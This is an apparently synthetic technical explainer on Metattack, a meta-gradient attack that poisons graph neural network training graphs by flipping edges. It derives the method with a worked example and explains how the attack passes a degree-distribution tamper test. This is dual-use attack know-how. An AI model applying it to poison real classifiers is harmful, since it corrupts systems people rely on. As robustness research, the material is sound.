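# Poisoning a graph's edges before training: Metattack and other meta-gradient attacks

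## Node classification on one graph and the poisoning problem

A graph neural network predicts something about each node of a graph, such as the topic of a paper or the customer type of a web user, from the node's own data and its links to other nodes. Metattack is an algorithm that damages such a model by adding and removing a small share of the links in the training graph before training. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced it and tested it on Citeseer, a citation graph of computer science papers. On the original graph, two kinds of graph neural network were more accurate than a logistic regression that used only the words in each paper. When trained on a graph in which Metattack had changed 5% of the links, both were less accurate than the regression.

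### Graphs and graph convolution

In node classification, we have a single graph, know the classes of some of its nodes, and want to predict the classes of the rest. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, the class is the paper's topic, and the features record which words occur in its text. For $N$ nodes with $D$ features each, two matrices store the edges and features. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually ignore the direction of a citation, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of $D$ numbers per node. $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled ones.

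The usual target of these attacks is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed for this task. The GCN first normalises the adjacency matrix. It adds a link from every node to itself, $\tilde{A}=A+I$, counts each node's links in the new matrix, $\tilde{d}_u=\sum_v \tilde{A}_{uv}$, and divides:

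$$\hat{A}_{uv}=\frac{\tilde{A}_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\,\tilde{d}_v}}$$

The two-layer model is then

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns each paper's word vector into a shorter list of numbers, and multiplication by $\hat{A}$ replaces that list with a weighted sum over the paper and its neighbours. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer does the same again with $W^{(1)}$, so that information arrives from two links away, and the softmax turns the outcome into probabilities: $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes alone,

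$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}=-\sum_{v\in V_L}\ln Z_{v,c_v}$$

where $c_v$ is the known class of $v$. Few labels suffice. Kipf and Welling used 20 papers per class, which on the citation graph Cora comes to 140 of 2,708 nodes.

Neighbours help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, a tendency called homophily. The usual measure is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) lists a homophily of 0.81 for the citation graph Cora-ML, 0.74 for Citeseer and 0.80 for PubMed. The gain in accuracy can be large. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) includes a benchmark comparison in which a two-layer GCN reached 79.8%, against 55.9% for a two-layer network without the graph.

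An attacker can exploit the same averaging. If a paper has three links, each to a paper that also has three, then all the $\tilde{d}$ values equal 4, and the first layer gives weight 0.25 to the paper itself and 0.25 to each neighbour. Adding one false link to a paper on another topic, which also had three links, raises $\tilde{d}$ to 5 for both endpoints. The paper's own weight falls to 0.20 and each true neighbour's to $1/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.22$, while the false neighbour's words enter with weight 0.20, nearly a fifth of the total.

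A false edge can also spoil the prediction for a paper it doesn't touch. In a two-layer network, an edge between one of that paper's neighbours and an unrelated paper can affect the prediction. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that the normalisation extends the reach to nodes three links away, though they doubt that an edge so far off is ever the most harmful choice. Training can spread the effect even further, because all nodes share the matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$, which are learned from the labelled nodes. An edge that distorts the representation of one labelled paper changes these weights, which apply to every paper in the graph, however distant.

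The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that this dependence can hurt robustness, as a few changes were enough to flip the predictions for chosen nodes. This was not obvious in advance because, as the paper observed, pooling evidence from several nodes might have made predictions harder to change.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

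Poisoning changes the data before training, while evasion changes the input to a trained model and leaves its weights alone. How people use the model determines which threat is realistic. In the inductive setting, the test nodes were not in the training graph. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one party that has large public networks to learn from and another that holds a private, unlabelled one. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are already in the training graph with all their features and edges, and only their labels are missing.

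The citation task is transductive, and Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion makes little sense there, because whoever runs the model will train it on the manipulated graph anyway. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise associate evasion mainly with inductive learning and poisoning with transductive learning. The division is not entirely clean, because in the transductive setting the same altered graph is used for both training and testing. Sun and colleagues note that inductive problems are common in practice but few papers on attacks address them, which limits how far results on citation graphs generalize.

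A targeted, or local, attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack, which many papers call untargeted, tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes. Metattack is global, and any wrong class counts as a success. Its measure is the misclassification rate, which is one minus the accuracy on the unlabelled nodes.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) classify attacks by what the attacker knows. White-box attackers have the model's parameters, the data and the labels. Black-box attackers have neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can query the model. Jin, Li and colleagues class Metattack as gray-box, between the two. Its attacker knows every node's features, every edge and the training labels, the same data the model's owner has, but not the target model's architecture, weights or outputs. Zügner and Günnemann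 also tested attackers who had only part of the graph.

An attacker who lacks the target model trains a stand-in, the surrogate model. Zügner and Günnemann took theirs from the 2018 work on targeted attacks. It is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. With that step gone the formula reads $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)})$, and because the two weight matrices now simply multiply each other, a single matrix $W$ can replace them:

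$$f_\theta(A,X)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2XW\right),\qquad \theta=\{W\}$$

The surrogate keeps the averaging over two links, which is the part that edges influence, and drops the non-linearity. $W$ has one row per feature and one column per class, so on Cora-ML it contains 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 numbers. To harm a real GCN, the attack must transfer from the surrogate to a different model, which is harder than attacking the surrogate itself.

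The attacker may flip up to $\Delta$ edges, where a flip adds an absent edge or removes a present one. Zügner and Günnemann also required that no node lose its last edge and that the distribution of degrees (the number of edges per node) stay almost the same. They checked the degree distribution with a statistical test from the 2018 work. The test fits a power law to the degrees before the attack, to those after it and to both sets together, then compares how well the separate and joint fits explain the data. The attacker may not make any flip that pushes the test statistic above roughly 0.004. The aim is to keep someone who inspects the graph from noticing the change.

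Researchers disagree about whether attacks should have to roughly preserve the graph's degree distribution. Zügner and Günnemann found that this rule barely weakened their attack and concluded that attackers in such studies should always obey it. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the same finding as a reason to drop the rule and keep only the budget, which limits the number of changes. They argued that the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many, and that a rule so easy to get around is at best a weak defence. Jin and colleagues consider a limit on the number of changes clearly insufficient as a test of whether people would notice the attack, and call for a better measure. The budget is still the only constraint that nearly all of this work shares, so its units matter.

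### The graphs, and what 5% of the edges means

Zügner and Günnemann used four graphs and kept only the largest connected component of each, meaning the largest part in which a path joins every pair of nodes. Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed are citation graphs. PolBlogs is a graph of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election, and its nodes have no features. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the edge counts and rounded down.

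| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | 5% budget, in edge flips | Same budget, in matrix entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 399 | 798 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 187 | 374 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 835 | 1,670 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 2,216 | 4,432 |

On Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows about one flip for every seven nodes. The citation graphs are sparse, with an average of 3.6 links per paper in Citeseer, so one false link makes up a large share of what a typical node receives from its neighbours. The share is smaller in PolBlogs, where a blog has about 27 links.

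The last column exists because one edge occupies two cells of a symmetric matrix, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$. Zügner and Günnemann count each edge once, so they write the limit as $\|\hat{A}-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$, where the left side is the number of cells in which the attacked matrix $\hat{A}$ differs from the clean matrix $A$. The literature also uses $\hat{A}$ for the normalised matrix in the GCN formula, which is a different matrix. Anyone who counts both directions of an edge would report the 399 flips on Cora-ML as about 798 changes. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026), a paper on repairing graphs rather than attacking them, has a table for directed edges that gives Cora 10,556 edges and puts 5% of them at 527. Attackers who count each edge once would call that 263 flips.

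Dataset names are a second source of confusion, because Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs and one name can cover several versions. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* lists Cora-ML with the same 2,810 nodes but 9,386 edges, which would raise a 5% budget from 399 flips to 469. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) gives 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges. Jin and colleagues used a version of Citeseer with 3,668 edges, on which Metattack made 183 flips at 5%. *EvA* (2025), an evolutionary search attack, still uses the 2019 node and edge counts for Cora-ML but lists a larger Citeseer, with 3,312 nodes and 4,732 edges. Small differences between published results at "5%" may therefore reflect different graphs.

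### An optimisation problem with another inside it

A poisoning attacker wants the graph that does the most damage *after* somebody has trained on it. Zügner and Günnemann write this as

$$\min_{\hat{G}\in\Phi(G)}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(\hat{G})\right)$$

Here $G=(A,X)$ is the clean graph, $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker can reach within the budget and other constraints, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is a loss that gets smaller as the model gets worse. This is a bilevel problem. The attacker picks a graph $\hat{G}$ in the outer problem, and training fits the weights $\theta^*$ to $\hat{G}$ in the inner problem. Evasion differs only in that the inner problem uses the clean graph $G$, so $\theta^*$ doesn't depend on the attacker's choice.

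The attacker cares about the error on the unlabelled nodes but cannot compute it, because their true classes are unknown. The attack must instead use either the loss on the labelled nodes or a loss on the unlabelled nodes based on guessed labels.

Even with a stand-in loss, the problem is hard for two reasons. First, each candidate graph has its own $\theta^*$, so finding the exact value of a flip takes a fresh training run. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, each a possible flip. Testing them all to find the best first flip would take 3.9 million training runs, and choosing 399 flips one after another this way would take about 1.6 billion, or fifty years at a second per run. Second, a sequence of best single flips may not be the best set of 399, and there are more than $10^{1765}$ such sets. In general, ignoring the symmetry of the matrix, Zügner and Günnemann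 count $\binom{N^2}{\Delta}$ possible attacks, which is of order $O(N^{2\Delta})$. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

The other obstacle is that edges are discrete. The usual way to search a space this large is gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, but each entry of $A$ must be 0 or 1. Nudging every entry by a hundredth would produce a matrix with 7.9 million non-zero cells instead of the original 15,962, and a citation graph in which each paper weakly cites every other paper. Metattack computes derivatives as if the entries were real numbers but uses them only to choose which entries to flip.

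### Attacks before 2019

Meta-gradient attacks rely mainly on a derivative taken through training, a technique that comes from work on tuning hyperparameters. These are the settings chosen before training, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, differentiated the training phase to find how the final result would respond to a slightly different setting.

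Research on attacks arrived at the bilevel problem separately. Mei and Zhu (2015) studied optimal attacks on training sets for simpler learners. According to Zügner and colleagues, this line of work used the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the end of training. The attacker can replace the inner training problem with that equation, which is one of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. They judged this method unusable for graph neural networks, which have too many weights and take discrete input. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) then poisoned models by back-gradient optimisation, which also differentiates through training. By Zügner and Günnemann's account, it worked on simple linear classifiers, had little success against deep networks on continuous data, and was not tried against deep networks on discrete data. All of these studies treated the training examples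 as independent of one another, which the nodes of a graph are not.

The 2018 work of Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann produced Nettack, the first attack on graph neural networks of this kind. It aims at one node $v_0$. Its authors state the full bilevel problem and then avoid it. They train the linear surrogate once, on the clean graph, and freeze $W$. With $W$ frozen, the product $XW$ is a constant, and the only thing that an edge can alter is the row of $\hat{A}^2$ that belongs to $v_0$. Nettack scores each permitted flip by how far it raises the best wrong class above the original one,

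$$\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0c}-\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}$$

makes the best flip, and repeats until it has used up the budget. A formula for updating single entries of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time keeps this fast. Only afterwards do the authors train a real GCN on the altered graph, to see whether the damage survives. It usually did when the attacker could change $v_0$ itself, and much less often when the attacker could change only other nodes.

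The shortcut works because edges close to a node directly affect its prediction, whatever the trained weights are. It is much less promising for a global attack. On Cora-ML, 399 edge flips touch at most 798 of the 2,810 nodes, so the attacker cannot rewire every node and has good reason to target the weights they all share. A surrogate with fixed weights gives no information about how to change them.

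## Metattack's algorithm: a gradient taken through training

Metattack differentiates the attacker's loss through the training run. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, as Bengio did with the strength of a penalty. The resulting meta-gradient has one number for each pair of nodes, which estimates how fast the attacker's loss after training would change if that pair's entry in the matrix changed slightly. The attack flips the entry that the meta-gradient suggests will help the attacker most, recalculates the meta-gradient, and repeats until it has used up its budget. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes Metattack as the method that introduced meta-gradients to graph poisoning.

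### Which loss the attacker raises

Ideally, the attacker would raise the test loss, the cross-entropy on $V_U$ with the true classes, but the attacker doesn't know those classes. Zügner and Günnemann therefore use two substitutes.

Meta-Train raises the training loss, the same cross-entropy on the labelled nodes that the model's owner tries to lower. The rationale is that a model with a high error on the nodes it trained on will very probably do badly on the others too. The paper notes that the converse fails, because an overfitted model has a low training loss and a high test loss. Meta-Train therefore cannot find harmful graphs on which the model fits the labelled nodes well but misclassifies the rest.

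Meta-Self raises a loss on the unlabelled nodes and puts guesses in place of the missing classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=-\sum_{v\in V_U}\ln Z_{v,\hat{c}_v}$$

Here $\hat{c}_v$ is the pseudo-label of node $v$, the class that the surrogate predicts for it after training on the clean graph. The attacker can compute these labels only because the setting is transductive. Only the attacker's loss uses them, and the surrogate still trains on the true labels of $V_L$. On the clean Citeseer graph, a GCN misclassifies 28.5% of the unlabelled papers. If the linear surrogate does about as well, more than a quarter of its pseudo-labels are wrong. For those papers, raising the loss moves the model away from a wrong answer, perhaps to the right one.

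To measure how much guessing the classes weakens the attack, Zügner and Günnemann also ran a version, called the oracle, that uses the true classes of all the unlabelled nodes. No real attacker could run it, and at a 5% budget it did only slightly better than Meta-Self on average.

The 2019 paper is inconsistent about signs. In its text, the attacker minimises $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ or $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ but chooses the flip with the highest score, which under those definitions would be the flip that helps the model most. The pseudocode differentiates $+\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ and also chooses the highest score, which is correct for the attacker's goal. Zügner and Günnemann's conference poster also states the problem as a maximisation, as does *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026), which proposes a successor to Metattack. The derivation here follows the pseudocode,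 so from now on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ stands for the training loss, the pseudo-label loss or the oracle's loss with a plus sign, and the attacker tries to maximise it.

### Two routes from an edge to the loss

Suppose the surrogate trains by plain gradient descent for $T$ steps, with learning rate $\alpha$, from random initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

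The matrix $A$ appears in every step, because the model averages over the graph each time it makes a prediction. The final weights are therefore a function of the graph, $\theta_T(A)$, and the attacker's loss depends on $A$ in two places, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta_T(A),A)$. For a single entry $a$ of the matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{da}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{d\theta_T}{da}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

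The direct term holds the trained weights fixed and measures how the final predictions change when the network averages over a slightly different graph. An evasion attacker needs only this term. The indirect term measures how the graph affected the weights during training. For each weight, it multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to that weight by how much the weight would have changed if the surrogate had trained on the altered graph, then adds up the products. On an undirected graph, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ change together, so the derivative for a pair of nodes is the sum of the derivatives for both entries.

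The derivative of the final weights comes from differentiating the update rule. Write $H_t$ for the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights at step $t$ (the Hessian), and $M_t$ for the mixed second derivative, once by the weights and once by $a$. Then

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{da}=\frac{d\theta_t}{da}-\alpha\left(M_t+H_t\,\frac{d\theta_t}{da}\right),\qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{da}=0$$

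$M_t$ is the change that the edge makes to the training gradient at step $t$ if the weights stay where they are. The term with $H_t$ accounts for earlier steps. By step $t$ the edge has already shifted the weights, so the surrogate takes its gradient at a different point. The recursion starts from zero because the random initial weights don't depend on the graph. Written out over all the steps, it becomes

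$$\frac{d\theta_T}{da}=-\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\alpha H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\alpha H_{t+1})\,M_t$$

At each training step, a change to the graph adds a shift to the weights, and later steps modify that shift. Where the training loss curves upward and the learning rate is small, the factors $(I-\alpha H)$ shrink early shifts, because further training moves the weights back towards a minimum.

In Metattack's linear surrogate, one can see exactly where $M_t$ comes from. Let $h_v$ be row $v$ of $\hat{A}^2X$, which holds the word counts of node $v$ after two rounds of averaging, $z_v$ the class probabilities the surrogate gives the node, and $y_v$ the vector with a 1 in the position of the true class. The training gradient is

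$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}=\sum_{v\in V_L}h_v^{\top}(z_v-y_v)$$

An edge can change this sum only by changing $h_v$ for some labelled node. If both ends of a possible edge are more than two links from every labelled node, $M_t$ is zero at every step, and so is the indirect term. Under Meta-Train the direct term is also zero, because the attacker's loss is computed over labelled nodes only, so the pair's score is zero. Under Meta-Self the direct term remains.

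Nobody calculates $d\theta_T/da$ for each pair separately. On Cora-ML the full table of derivatives, 20,153 weights by 7.9 million matrix entries, would have about 159 billion numbers. Backpropagation works from the other end. It starts with the vector $p_T=\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}/\partial\theta_T$, which has one number per weight, and moves back through the training steps with

$$p_t=(I-\alpha H_t)\,p_{t+1}$$

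At each step of the backward pass, the software adds $-\alpha M_t^{\top}p_{t+1}$ to a running total for the whole matrix, which starts as the direct term. It can compute the product of $H_t$ with a vector without building $H_t$, but the attacker has to keep the weights from every training step in memory. One training run and one backward pass give a score for every pair of nodes.

Unrolling also removes a condition that limited the older poisoning attacks, whose zero-gradient equation holds only once training has converged. The recursion holds after any number of steps, and Zügner and Günnemann stop at $T=100$. They use gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients. In its common form, with $m_{t+1}=\mu m_t+\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ and $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha m_{t+1}$, the recursion gains a second line and is otherwise the same:

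$$\frac{dm_{t+1}}{da}=\mu\frac{dm_t}{da}+M_t+H_t\frac{d\theta_t}{da},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{da}=\frac{d\theta_t}{da}-\alpha\frac{dm_{t+1}}{da}$$

### A worked example with three nodes

A small example uses a surrogate model with a single weight $w$. A node's score is $wh$, where $h$ is the sum of its own feature and its neighbours' features. The model predicts class $+1$ for a positive score and class $-1$ for a negative one. The loss of a node with class $y$ and score $s$ is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. The graph has three nodes and, at first, no edges. Node L has feature 1 and the known label $+1$, node U has feature 1 and the pseudo-label $+1$, and node V has feature $-2$. The surrogate trains on L alone, with one step of gradient descent from $w=0$ at learning rate 1. The attacker's loss counts only U.

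Let $a$ be the matrix entry for the pair L–V, 0 without the edge and 1 with it. The sums are

$$h_L=1-2a,\qquad h_U=1$$

At $w=0$ the model gives L a probability of one half, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to $w$ is $-h_L/2$. One step of training gives

$$w_1=0+\tfrac12 h_L=0.5-a$$

and U's loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w_1})=\ln(1+e^{a-0.5})$. Without the edge, $w_1=0.5$ and the loss is 0.474.

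For the meta-gradient, start with the direct term. With $w$ held at 0.5, U's score is $0.5\times h_U=0.5$, and $a$ appears nowhere in it. The edge L–V doesn't touch U, so the direct term is zero, and an attacker who keeps the weights fixed would conclude that the edge is harmless. For the indirect term, the training gradient at $w=0$ is $-h_L/2=-0.5+a$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is 1, so $M_0=1$. The recursion then gives $dw_1/da=0-1\times(1+0)=-1$. The derivative of U's loss with respect to the weight is $-1/(1+e^{0.5})=-0.378$, and the product is

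$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{da}=0+(-0.378)\times(-1)=+0.378$$

Adding the edge and retraining gives $h_L=-1$ and $w_1=-0.5$. U's score falls to $-0.5$ and its loss rises to 0.974, an increase of exactly 0.5. V's large negative feature outweighs L's own, so the only example of class $+1$ now has a negative sum. The model therefore learns that negative sums mean $+1$, and it misclassifies U, whose data and links are unchanged. The meta-gradient has the right sign but underestimates the increase in loss, because it is the slope at $a=0$ and the slope grows to 0.622 by $a=1$.

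The other two possible edges divide the effect differently.

| Edge added to the empty graph | Direct term | Indirect term | Meta-gradient | U's loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L–V | 0 | +0.378 | +0.378 | 0.974 |
| U–V | +0.378 | 0 | +0.378 | 0.974 |
| L–U | −0.189 | −0.189 | −0.378 | 0.127 |

L–V and U–V do equal harm here because the attacker's loss counts a single node. If there were a hundred unlabelled nodes like U, with no links among them, adding L–V would raise the loss of each by 0.5, and its meta-gradient would be 37.8. An edge from V to one of the hundred would still have a meta-gradient of 0.378 and would harm only that node. This is why an attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere would target the shared weights.

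The two harmful edges also cancel each other. With both in place, training still gives $w=-0.5$, but U now has V as a neighbour and $h_U=-1$, so its score returns to $+0.5$ and its loss to 0.474. An attacker who made the two highest-scoring flips from the first calculation at once would achieve nothing. After adding L–V and training again, the meta-gradient for U–V is $-0.622$, which correctly shows that U–V is a bad second choice.

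With a single training step, the Hessian term is zero, so the second half of the recursion has had no work to do. A second step brings it in. Without the edge, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.878. At this step $M_1=0.520$, so the edge again pushes the weight down. The Hessian is $H_1=0.235$, and it multiplies the earlier shift of $-1$, which gives a correction the other way. A lower weight fits L less well, and the second step pulls it up harder. Together,

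$$\frac{dw_2}{da}=-1-(0.520-0.235)=-1.285$$

The derivative of U's loss with respect to the weight is now $-0.294$, and the meta-gradient is 0.377, almost the same as before. But the true effect of the edge has grown, with U's loss rising from 0.348 to 1.225, an increase of 0.878.

The same graph shows how Meta-Train can go wrong. Meta-Train uses the loss on the labelled node L, whose score after one step is $w_1h_L=h_L^2/2$. Adding the edge L–V flips the sign of $h_L$, but squaring removes the sign, so the score stays at 0.5 and the training loss at 0.474, although U's loss doubles. The model still fits L as well as before, with a weight that is wrong for everything else. Meta-Train's gradient for this edge is $+0.755$ because the training loss rises as $a$ increases from 0, reaches 0.693 at $a=0.5$, and then falls back. Meta-Train would therefore pick the right edge here, but only because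 of a rise in training loss that disappears once the edge is fully added.

### Algorithm 1 step by step

Zügner and Günnemann's pseudocode for Meta-Self has eight steps. Its inputs are the graph, the budget $\Delta$, the number of training steps $T$ and the labels of $V_L$.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph with the known labels.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabelled node, and keep these pseudo-labels for the rest of the attack.
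3. Set $\hat{A}=A$. Repeat steps 4 to 8 as long as $\hat{A}$ differs from $A$ in fewer than $2\Delta$ cells.
4. Draw new random weights $\theta_0$ and train the surrogate on $\hat{A}$ for $T$ steps, again with the known labels only.
5. Calculate $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ with the final weights $\theta_T$ and backpropagate through all $T$ steps to the matrix $\hat{A}$.
6. Turn the meta-gradient into a score for each pair, $S(u,v)=\nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}\,(1-2\hat{A}_{uv})$.
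7. Find the pair with the highest score among the flips that the constraints permit.
8. Add the edge if it is absent and remove it if it is present.

When the loop ends, $\hat{A}$ is the poisoned graph, and someone else trains the real model on it. The Meta-Train variant uses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ as the loss in step 5, so it needs no pseudo-labels. The oracle variant uses the true classes instead of pseudo-labels.

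The factor in step 6 turns a derivative, which describes what happens when an entry grows, into a prediction about a flip. The factor is $+1$ for an absent edge, whose entry of 0 can only grow, and $-1$ for a present edge, whose entry of 1 can only shrink. In the three-node example, once the graph contains L–V, the derivative for that entry is $+0.622$. The score for removing the edge is therefore $-0.622$, and removal would indeed undo the damage.

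For Cora-ML at a 5% budget, the loop runs 399 times, for a total of 39,900 training steps and 399 backward passes through them. This takes far less computation than trying out the flips. But the attacker chooses each flip using a gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, while a flip changes an edge's value all the way from 0 to 1 or back. The resulting errors have led to work on correcting the gradient.

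The loop greedily takes the best single flip each time without planning ahead, though retraining in every pass lets each choice reflect the flips already made. As written, it also has no rule for stopping early. After the three-node attacker adds L–V, the three remaining options score $-0.622$ (remove it again), $-0.622$ (add U–V) and 0 (add L–U). An attacker with a budget of two would have to add L–U, which would lower U's loss from 0.974 to 0.693. In a graph with millions of pairs, some flip will almost always have a positive score, so this hardly matters in practice.

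Step 2 has drawn more criticism. Peng and Xu argue that pseudo-labels from the clean graph become outdated as the attack alters the graph, and that assigning a single class to each node discards the surrogate's uncertainty. In their attack, MetaDist, a second model, the teacher, supplies class probabilities for every unlabelled node, and the attacker looks for flips that make the surrogate disagree with the teacher. In each round, Peng and Xu adjust the teacher's weights by one small step, using the surrogate's last training gradient. Training the teacher afresh on the altered graph would make it agree with the surrogate, leaving no disagreement to increase.

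Their ablation suggests that stale labels and hard labels were the lesser problem. When they kept the teacher and its updates but measured disagreement by the standard KL divergence, a GCN trained on the poisoned Cora graph was 74.95% accurate, against 75.22% under Meta-Self at the same 5% budget. This variant's largest gain over Meta-Self across four graphs was 2.6 points, on PolBlogs. Most of MetaDist's advantage came from reversing the order of the two models in the KL divergence, which lowered accuracy on Cora to 67.23%.

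Peng and Xu attribute this to where each loss concentrates its gradient. For cross-entropy, the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to a node's class scores before the softmax sum to $2(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label. The sum is largest when $q$ is near zero, for nodes that the model already misclassifies with high confidence and that the attacker gains nothing by attacking further. The standard KL divergence has the same fault. The reversed KL divergence has small gradients for nodes classified with high confidence, rightly or wrongly, and large ones for the undecided nodes in between. In the three-node example, the flip that misclassifies U increases the size of the slope of U's loss with respect to its score from 0.378 to 0.622, so the attack would put more weight on U once it is already misclassified.

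Many people who run Metattack use a reimplementation. The one in DeepRobust, a Python library of attacks and defences, defaults to 100 inner steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. Its parameter $\lambda$ mixes the two losses as $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$. The example in the documentation sets $\lambda=0$, which is Meta-Self, but the default is 0.5. Zügner and Günnemann reported results for an equal mixture only with approximations of the meta-gradient that take less computation, so DeepRobust's default, which uses the exact meta-gradient, is an attack that their paper didn't test. The example's surrogate also differs slightly from the original. It is a GCN with 16 hidden units and no ReLU, and it keeps two weight matrices where the original has one. On Cora-ML that makes 46,176 weights instead of 20,153. The two models can express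 the same predictions there, but gradient descent takes a different path through the weights, and the meta-gradient depends on that path.

### Which flips the constraints permit

Step 7 considers only permitted flips. To ensure that no node loses its last edge, DeepRobust forbids removing any edge with an endpoint that has no other edges. In the three-node example, the attacker could not take L–V away again, since L and V have no other edges.

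The rule on the degree distribution takes more work. Zügner and colleagues assume that the degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$ (this $\alpha$ is not the learning rate). They estimate the exponent from the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all degrees that reach some minimum $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha\approx 1+|\mathcal{D}|\left[\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\frac{d}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

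If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a fit, the statistic that compares the two separate fits with the pooled one is

$$\Lambda=2\left(\ell_{\text{clean}}+\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\right)$$

$\Lambda$ is near zero when one exponent describes both graphs as well as two separate ones do. For large samples, if both sets of degrees come from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

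Zügner and colleagues set the test's critical p-value at 0.95, which corresponds to $\Lambda<0.004$. They reasoned that somebody checking a graph for tampering would worry more about missing it than about false alarms. A statistician who wanted to avoid false alarms would reject the hypothesis of a common power law only at a p-value below 0.05. At the 0.95 threshold, two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

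The rule barely weakened Metattack, though it sounds very strict. The form of the statistic suggests why. An altered graph isn't an independent draw, because most of its nodes keep their old degree. $\Lambda$ also depends on the degrees through only two quantities for each graph, the number of nodes in $\mathcal{D}$ and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. Any set of flips that leaves both nearly unchanged will pass, wherever in the graph the flips are. A flip changes two degrees, so the attacker can update both quantities with little computation and check every candidate.

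Some papers that use Metattack apply the test, such as *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025), but others don't. DeepRobust applies it by default, with the same cutoff of 0.004, but the documentation's example for Metattack turns it off. Published results that use the library may therefore come from the attack with or without the test.

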